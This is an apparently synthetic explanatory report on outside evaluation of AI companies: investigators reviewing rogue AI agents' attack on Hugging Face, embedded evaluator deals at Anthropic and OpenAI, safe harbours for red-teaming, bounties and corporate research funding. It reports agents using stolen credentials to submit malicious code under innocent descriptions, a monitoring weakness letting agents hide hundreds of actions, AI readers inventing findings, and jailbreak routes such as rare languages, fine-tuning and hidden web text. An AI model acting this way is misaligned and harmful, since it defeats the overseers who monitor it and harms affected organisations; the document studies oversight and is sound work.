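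The three researchers could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, longer than *War and Peace*. They therefore had AI agents read the transcripts and pick out passages for a person to check. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the researchers used about $400,000 of free credits.

The AI readers were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was malicious. Together they wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. The readers were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5% or so of the attackers. The researchers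 noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team of people could have finished in the time available.

OpenAI set the dates the researchers could cover, and the seven questions in scope were about what the agents had done and why. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, or the agents' later break-in to the company's infrastructure. So they could explain the agents' behavior but could not judge how well the company had responded.

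OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private report, and the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from calling in investigators after future incidents had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

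OpenAI and METR published separate reports on 26 August, both covered in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI wrote that the outside investigators' assessment had informed its own analysis. The assessment did change which records OpenAI gathered for them, since the company compiled the larger set of transcripts to meet their objection.

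### The promises of 12 September

Less than three weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and Altman matched the promise the same day. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's promise was supposed to let evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

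The promise fits the essay's call for a slowdown. A company that slows down has to trust that its rivals are doing the same, and outsiders working inside several companies could in principle check this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call. President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

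"Employee-like" is a demanding standard if a company takes it literally. An employee who studies a model's safety can open the training records, read what colleagues wrote to each other when a test failed, and ask an engineer why nobody ran it again. She can also investigate a suspicion in parts of the company she wasn't assigned to examine.

The companies wanted more control than the promises implied. Reuters reported in mid-October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, published by CNA as *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, said they also worried that evaluators might take what they learned to a rival. Security is a problem for evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed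 its systems, although it believed they had not reached sensitive information.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in them, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Recent press reports about the companies' demands, or METR's imminent publication of its own preferred terms, may have helped. Amodei had also made a public promise that Anthropic would have found embarrassing to break.

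Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

1. Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.
2. At the second level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they may challenge publicly.
3. At the third level, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those at the second.

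In October METR was the only evaluator at the third level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says these include customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture. CNA lists the same three as things METR may not see. Both can be accurate, because researchers who work in an office for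 months may overhear things they aren't allowed to look up. METR may describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material.

Customer data and legal advice are fairly easy to exclude without weakening a safety assessment. Architecture is harder to exclude because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning appears as readable text, which evaluators depend on heavily. If Anthropic adopted a design that hid more of the reasoning, METR might notice that its monitoring had got worse but be unable to examine the cause.

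Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could matter more than the laptops, because employees can tell the team about problems it would not have known to search for in the company's files.

Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator before it named METR. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. METR does not have this conflict, since it takes no payment from Anthropic.

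### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, about two months after Altman's promise. It called the agreements the first phase of its embedded assessments and said they supported its commitments under the White House accord. Depending on what each assessment needs, the evaluators get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this will let the evaluators "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

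Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. The team will assess four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will supply selected models, including unreleased ones, and versions saved partway through training. Apollo will also receive relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, and examples of behaviour that the company's monitors flagged.

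Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge those conclusions.

Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. If an engineer says, for example, that one stage of training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule stops Apollo from publishing rumours and misunderstandings, and readers would learn something from a refusal. But if an employee reports a problem that left no trace in the files, Apollo can't publish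 it unless OpenAI confirms it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at a task. It will be able to sample saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and tests, and records from OpenAI's monitors. METR sets its own priorities within that run, so it could find failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

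Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in their training. It will see selected models, test results and safety documents, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence release decisions.

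Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he seems right. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping engineers fix a training run doesn't give the public an independent judgment of it.

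### How the terms compare

METR published its own proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. The proposal divides the work into three subjects. The first is alignment, where evaluators would analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether its training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. The second is control, meaning whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm. The third is how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

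| | METR's proposal | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Alignment and incidents, control of internal agents, speed of AI research | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | An agreed task for each evaluator, mostly on alignment, training and safeguards |
| Internal systems | Evaluators disclose limits on access | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams can use, with three exclusions | Material chosen for each task; no access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
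| Contact with staff | Private interviews | Company encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; evaluators can ask to speak to others |
| Publication | Timely | No company veto | Two reports from Apollo; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Evaluators disclose them | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

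Anthropic's terms come close to the proposal, probably because METR wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. The clearest gap is in the interviews, where Anthropic encourages employees to talk but doesn't guarantee that their manager won't learn what they said.

OpenAI's terms differ most in what the evaluators may examine. METR wanted to analyse internal incidents and used the Hugging Face attack as its example, but the first phase is limited to one training run. Around the time of the announcement, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. If he is even partly right, evaluators with access to internal incidents would have had many to investigate.

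### Approved contacts and missing standards

Evaluators at OpenAI can have substantive conversations only with employees the company has approved in advance, and must involve management before speaking with anyone else, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on NPR reporting. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that unrestricted conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

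Suppose an engineer switched off a monitor because it was slowing down training, and she isn't on the list of employees approved to speak to the evaluator. The evaluator has to learn that she exists, guess that she knows something useful and ask management for permission to speak to her. By then, she and her manager both know that the evaluator is interested. Without access to Slack, the evaluator also can't come across the message in which she told her team that the monitor was off. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, even an approved employee might keep her answers short.

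Mikita Balesni, one of the three, wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, another of the three, complained that OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Both men are in a dispute with the company, but their description of the scheme matches the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published.

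Mowshowitz's more basic objection to the scope is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could find that a model behaves well without learning that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. At Anthropic, METR can examine practices as well as models. This difference matters more than the one in office equipment to anyone who wants to know whether a company keeps its commitments.

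OpenAI's spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations. She said the company expects to deepen these relationships and help establish best practice. OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what evaluators learn informally.

Starting small is a sensible way to handle secrets worth billions of dollars. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, criticised the narrow scope of METR's project but called the collaborations reasonable as a first step. OpenAI also voluntarily chose four capable organisations. Nobody has standardised this work, but METR's proposal and Anthropic's terms had both been public for a month, so OpenAI had examples to work from. Altman had also promised access like an employee's, not access that met an industry standard, and OpenAI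 knows what access its employees have.

### Six people and the bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison hurt Anthropic's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures refined over decades. Krell expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he wanted Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable.

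METR has a narrower job than a bank examiner, since it doesn't have to check loans, accounts and money laundering controls. It can also have AI agents read for it. In the Hugging Face investigation, three people covered an enormous number of records this way but could verify little themselves. A larger team could verify more. Money should not be METR's main obstacle to adding people, because it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

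Bank examiners differ from METR's six researchers at Anthropic more in legal power than in number. An examiner works for a government agency, and the law lets her demand the bank's records. Her agency can fine the bank or order it to change what it is doing, and the bank can't send her away. The METR researchers are at Anthropic because the company invited them. If they find something alarming, they can tell the managers and then the public, but they can't require anybody to act.

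METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings, allowing customers, investors and legislators to respond. Bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, so a depositor may learn of a problem only after the bank is in serious trouble. Publishing works only if the findings appear soon enough to be useful and contain enough evidence to persuade people outside the company.

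Regulators rotate examiners partly because people who work alongside a bank's staff for years can start to see things as the bank does. METR's researchers are open to the same influence, perhaps more so because they also depend on the company's goodwill. They acknowledged this about the Hugging Face report after only six days at OpenAI. Rotation would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators in the field, but giving a second organisation equal access to Anthropic would let readers compare its judgment with METR's.

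### What evaluators have found inside

The published results come mostly from work that began before the two schemes. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the computers it issued them stayed in the building.

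The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and also found new weaknesses. The work at OpenAI is among the clearest cases of outsiders changing what a company does, because the researchers found specific weaknesses that the company then reported fixing. However, OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system at the time and might have later found some of them itself.

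The terms of this evaluation were stricter than those of the Hugging Face investigation, which overlapped with it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. CNA reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they expected more openness in future. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most evaluations, because a detailed account of a monitoring system's weaknesses could end up in the training data of the models that system monitors.

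METR's autumn study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research examined a company's internal work much more closely. METR's researchers interviewed about 15 key employees, within an agreed scope that excluded especially sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration met frequently with METR to discuss the data.

The internal data covered far more than test scores. According to passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, METR saw figures on the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It also saw how much code employees had produced and which people Anthropic credited with particular advances. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

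To measure progress, METR used an Anthropic index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave its overall estimate a wider range, presumably because a benchmark index is an imperfect measure of what models can do.

The assessment included three recent unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which had finished training between July and October. These models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with the release of Mythos, without a lasting change in its rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. He also notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

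METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and progress is now twice as fast, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. Employees told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more by itself.

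Infobae lists several reasons why the estimate could be wrong. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster at those than at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, the acceleration could increase if AI takes over more research tasks.

METR saw no sign that a lack of computing power, data or better methods would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. An evaluator given only one batch of information might have stopped at one of the earlier views and been more confident in it.

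Anthropic could redact so much of the report, which was about 100 pages long, because the study's terms let it remove any non-public information. The October arrangement is stricter and allows redactions only for categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. Much of what Anthropic removed seems to concern the causes of the acceleration, and most of that would not obviously fit these categories. If METR repeats the study, Anthropic will have to publish considerably more or explain which category covers what it removes.

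## Research done without a company's permission

Few academics will ever work in Anthropic's offices or get two weeks of access to an unreleased model. Most study the models available to the public, often without asking the company that made them.

A company that invites evaluators chooses who they are and what they study, which is usually the dangers listed in its own safety policy. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a popular chatbot will describe methods of self-harm to a teenager who writes in Welsh and reaches the subject only after forty messages. She can open an account and test this herself, even if the company has never thought of the question and she knows no one there.

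*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that uninvited researchers found in released models. For example, requests in less common languages got past GPT-4's safeguards, and customers could remove a model's safety training by training it further through the company's own interface.

When a closed chatbot declines a request, a researcher using an ordinary account often can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model refused, or the website cut off the answer. The company may also change or withdraw the model partway through a study, and then nobody can repeat the study.

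### Terms, bans and lawsuits

The psychologist can only get her answer by trying to make the chatbot do something its rules forbid. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included getting around safeguards, and the paper concludes that the terms rule out independent attempts to break those safeguards.

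Some clauses also affect researchers who aren't trying to attack a model. Anthropic did not let customers build systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, although many social scientists study this. OpenAI required users to get its approval for national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct way to apply. They read documents and did not interview researchers, so their work can show what companies could enforce but not how often companies do so.

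The most likely penalty is a closed account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They do describe the case of one co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who had found what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds and blocked credit cards and email addresses, so regaining access could cost hundreds of dollars.

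A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening for researchers. American law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or break technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues take most of their examples from software security. Their example from generative AI is the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to build its case.

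Their evidence that such threats deter research comes from informal talks among themselves and with colleagues. Researchers waited for someone else to go first, chose milder topics, or shared results only with close contacts. The authors admit the sample is skewed because it leaves out anyone who gave up on the research. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, so some researchers may have been more careful than necessary. The fear is believable, but the paper can't show how much research it prevented.

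### The request for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues published their paper in March 2024 alongside an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research.

The paper separates a legal safe harbour, which protects researchers from lawsuits by the company, from a technical one, which protects their accounts. The psychologist needs both, because she could otherwise lose her account halfway through the study, along with any other project that relied on it, or be sued after publishing. Neither would protect her from prosecution. In some countries it is a crime to generate certain images even for a test, and only a government can make an exception.

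The authors also wanted someone other than the company to judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for conventional security research in 2024, but both reserved "sole discretion" over who qualified. A researcher cannot rely on a safe harbour if the company can decide, after reading her paper, that it never applied to her.

For account protection, the paper sketches a procedure:

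1. The researcher registers her institution, account, topic and timetable before she starts, and lists the sensitive subjects that will break the usage rules.
2. She reports any flaws through the same platform, so the company can connect them to her registration.
3. If the company's systems flag her account, staff look for the registration. They may suspend an account that has none.
4. For a registered account, they check whether she belongs to a recognised institution, whether the violations match her plan, and whether she has followed the rules on disclosure.
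5. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account and explain why to her institution or supervisor. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days.

Alternatively, a company could let trusted universities and non-profits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for researchers who used Meta's social media data.

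The proposal changed OpenAI's policy before the letter appeared. The company read an early draft and, in late January 2024, extended its safe harbour from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This is the authors' own account, but the new wording is so close to their request that OpenAI probably would not have added it that month without them. The authors thought the scope was still ambiguous.

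### Reporting a flaw

Longpre and colleagues borrowed most of their rules from software security. Someone who finds a security flaw in a program reports it privately to the maker, keeps the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and then publishes them. The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI publicly credits researchers who report conventional software flaws, if they ask. If a researcher and a company disagree about good faith, the standard terms of HackerOne, which runs reporting schemes for other companies, refer them to common practice in the field.

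These rules fit AI models less well. A programmer can usually repair a software bug by changing some code, but there is no faulty line of code to fix when a sentence tricks a model into explaining how to make a poison. Training the model to resist that sentence may leave a hundred similar ones that still work. After 90 days, the researcher may have to choose between publishing a trick that still works and staying silent about the danger. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers differed widely on whether to publish their prompts at all.

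Companies' reward schemes favour flaws that look like software bugs. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks a customer's AI agent. To qualify, such an attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI will also consider other flaws that lead directly to harm if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The flaw the psychologist found could easily be harmful enough, but fixing it might mean training the model better in Welsh, which is hard to call a discrete step.

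In January 2026, HackerOne tried to extend the legal protections with a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. It says the safe harbour gives companies and researchers a shared standard for authorised testing (HackerOne, 2026). At companies that choose to adopt it, researchers would not have to study a different set of rules for every model.

### What companies offered in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

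| Company | Flaws it paid outsiders to find | What they could publish | Other help for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ways past its biology filters, up to $35,000; security flaws | Only that the scheme existed and that they took part | Usually $1,000 in credits |
| OpenAI | Ways past GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, $25,000 for the first complete success | Nothing about prompts, answers or findings | Up to $1,000 in credits |
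| Google | Security and abuse flaws in its AI products, up to $20,000 | Their findings, after giving Google notice | Grants, sometimes with access to models |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as leaked training data, up to $30,000 | Their findings, after a reasonable time for Meta to investigate | No grants or mentoring found |
| xAI | Conventional security flaws only, up to $20,000 | Nothing until xAI closed the report | None found |
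| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public scheme found | – | Models to download |

The index's summary lists Meta's bounties as covering catastrophic risks, but its detailed entry on Meta mentions only privacy and security. OpenAI's public bounty for safety issues is not in the table because it excludes jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI pays for those in separate private campaigns.

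The largest rewards for jailbreaks came with the strictest secrecy. OpenAI kept the non-disclosure agreement when it moved its biology bounty to GPT-5.6. Anthropic can use or publish participants' submissions indefinitely. Such bounties may well improve a safeguard, but the public doesn't learn how easily it failed. Google's terms are better for academics, who need to publish.

Free credits help a researcher who can't afford a large test, but they don't protect her account. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says that participants are not exempt from the company's usage policy, even for research on jailbreaks, and directs those researchers to the confidential bounty. People who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption for them. This is convenient for the company because it knows whom it is trusting, but it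 is also the favouritism that Longpre and colleagues complained about two years earlier.

Outside rankings put some pressure on companies to do better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, including whether a company discloses its policy on suing good-faith evaluators. OpenAI earned the point for a public AI bounty and Anthropic did not. But a transparency index rewards companies for stating their policies clearly, even if those policies are harsh.

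### The companies' reasons

Misuse is the best reason for restriction. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found about 35 research efforts with potentially worrying biological activity in 30 days and had blocked multiple accounts. Users in its five case studies had got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, which included research on bird flu and the family of viruses that causes smallpox. These users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether they meant harm, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

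The check on institutions in Longpre and colleagues' procedure is weaker than it looks, because a university email address would not have settled the matter. Registration would help in another way, because the company could compare a scientist's behaviour with the plan she declared, and a scientist who hid her plan would get no protection.

Companies also have reasons for confidentiality. A working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a researcher, so it is sensible to delay publication, though this supports waiting 90 days much better than never publishing.

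Companies also want to stop rivals from using their models to build competing ones, and this can affect ordinary academic work. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026) reports a complaint by a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who had used Claude to run a pipeline preparing training data for another model. The student said that Anthropic cut off sessions and switched the account from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5. Anthropic had not commented, and the student is the only source for the story.

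Some restrictions are mistakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes a user's complaint that OpenAI had banned them for using its coding agent to reverse-engineer Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer said that such blocks were largely accidental and that the company was fixing the problem. The complaint reached the engineer on social media, but a researcher with fewer followers would need a proper appeals process.

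Supporting researchers also takes resources. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications for credits in a single week, and it does not reply to unsuccessful applicants or explain its decisions. Universities could do some of the vetting, but they would need staff, and some would refuse to be responsible for what a researcher did with a model. Davidson and colleagues suggest a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. A company would have to write it only once, but someone would still have to decide which research was genuine.

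Even a researcher with a protected account may not get an answer, because recent Claude models restrict many biological questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses. The researcher needs the company to switch those safeguards off.

### Models that anyone can download

Researchers avoid most of these problems with open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers without an account that a company could close. Matt Brown, a security consultant who had run into similar restrictions on commercial models, used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

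A researcher who has a model's weights can examine its internal workings, remove its safeguards and repeat the same test years later. DeepSeek also publishes versions saved partway through training, which let outsiders study how a behaviour develops. DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, yet academics working without permission can examine their models far more closely than those of Anthropic, which ranked first. Licences can still impose conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of a lawsuit over intellectual property.

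But an open model is a poor substitute for a closed product. ChatGPT is a model plus filters, hidden instructions and staff who act on warnings, and OpenAI can change any of these overnight. If the psychologist tests Alibaba's Qwen in Welsh, her results may suggest what to try on ChatGPT. To find out whether it works there, she has to test ChatGPT itself, using an account that OpenAI can close.

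## Company money and researchers' independence

A company that can close a researcher's account may also fund her work. AI companies give outside researchers grants, free use of models, fellowships, part-time posts and paid contracts, and later hire many of them. Much AI research would not happen without this support, but it gives researchers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they study. There is decent data on how many researchers take company money, but much less evidence on how it changes what they write.

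### What companies give

Much of the support is free use of a model. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives credits to academics and non-profit researchers. The Australian National University announced in April that it was one of four Australian research institutions to join, and that it was building Claude into new computing courses (ANU, 2026). Anthropic has also given economists at the University of Chicago business accounts and training as part of a project on how AI affects jobs, so an economist who studies whether Claude replaces workers depends on Anthropic for one of her tools.

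| What the company gives | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Credits for ordinary projects | Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes for outside researchers, mid-2026 | Usually $1,000 at Anthropic, up to $1,000 at OpenAI |
| Credits for one large inquiry | OpenAI, for the Hugging Face investigation | About $400,000 |
| Safety grants | A fund associated with the Frontier Model Forum | More than $10 million in total |
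| A programme shared with government | Amazon and the US National Science Foundation, on fairness in AI (by 2020) | $20 million between them |
| Research infrastructure | Nvidia, for Ai2, a non-profit that builds open models | $77 million |

xAGI Labs reported Nvidia's contribution to Ai2 alongside $75 million from the National Science Foundation, so a chipmaker supplied slightly more than the government did.

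Companies and universities also share people. The faculty of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, has included a vice president of Google and the heads of AI groups at Uber and Nvidia. The institute gets about a third of its money from industry.

### How many academics take the money

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked what 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had published about grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, 77 of whom (52%) had received a grant or award from these companies. The share rose to 84% when they also counted company support during a professor's training and past company jobs, internships or consulting work.

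The other 118 professors had published too little about their funding to be classified. The true share with direct funding could therefore be from 29%, if none of the 118 had it, to 73%, if all of them did. The 52% figure is probably somewhat high, because professors who win a Google award have a reason to mention it on their websites, while those who have won nothing may not list their funding at all.

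Of the 33 professors who had written at least one paper on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had direct funding from companies. Abdalla and Abdalla treat this as a serious conflict of interest, and it may be one. But the share was the same among professors who worked on any kind of AI (48 of 83), so there is no sign in these figures that companies singled out likely critics.

The study counts a single award from ten years ago the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory today. It shows that contact with company money is normal in these four departments, but not how many professors would struggle without it. All four are elite departments, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from them.

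### The comparison with tobacco

The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies ran advertisements in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They set up a research council that by 1986 had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

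Much of this research was good. But the people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They funded work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets, and most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors received a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

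A funder can mislead a whole field without anyone falsifying a result, by choosing which honest studies to pay for. Tobacco companies did this, as files made public through lawsuits show. Nobody has similar files from AI companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they cannot prove any intention to influence academics. Their closest evidence is a set of leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before writing on certain subjects. Those instructions applied to Google's employees and affected academics who wrote papers with them, but they do not show how Google treats professors who only receive its grants.

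The comparison has other limits, which the paper mostly concedes. Doctors can count the deaths cigarettes cause, while the harms of AI are harder to measure and come with large benefits. A lung specialist could also study smokers without help from a tobacco company, whereas much research on AI requires access to a company's systems.

### Which questions get asked

If companies steer research by choosing what to support, the subjects of published papers should reflect that. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words such as "clinician",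 "phishing" and "addictive". When a paper had authors from several institutions, they gave each institution credit for its share.

The companies concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, while the universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, so the companies' choice of subjects probably affects what other researchers work on next.

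Strauss and colleagues stress that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The figure for universities was only slightly higher, at 6%, and medicine and misinformation account for the difference. Universities published 53 papers on each, while companies published nine on medicine and eight on misinformation. The other high-stakes subjects together made up about 3% of papers in each group. In proportion to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on hallucinations and similar errors.

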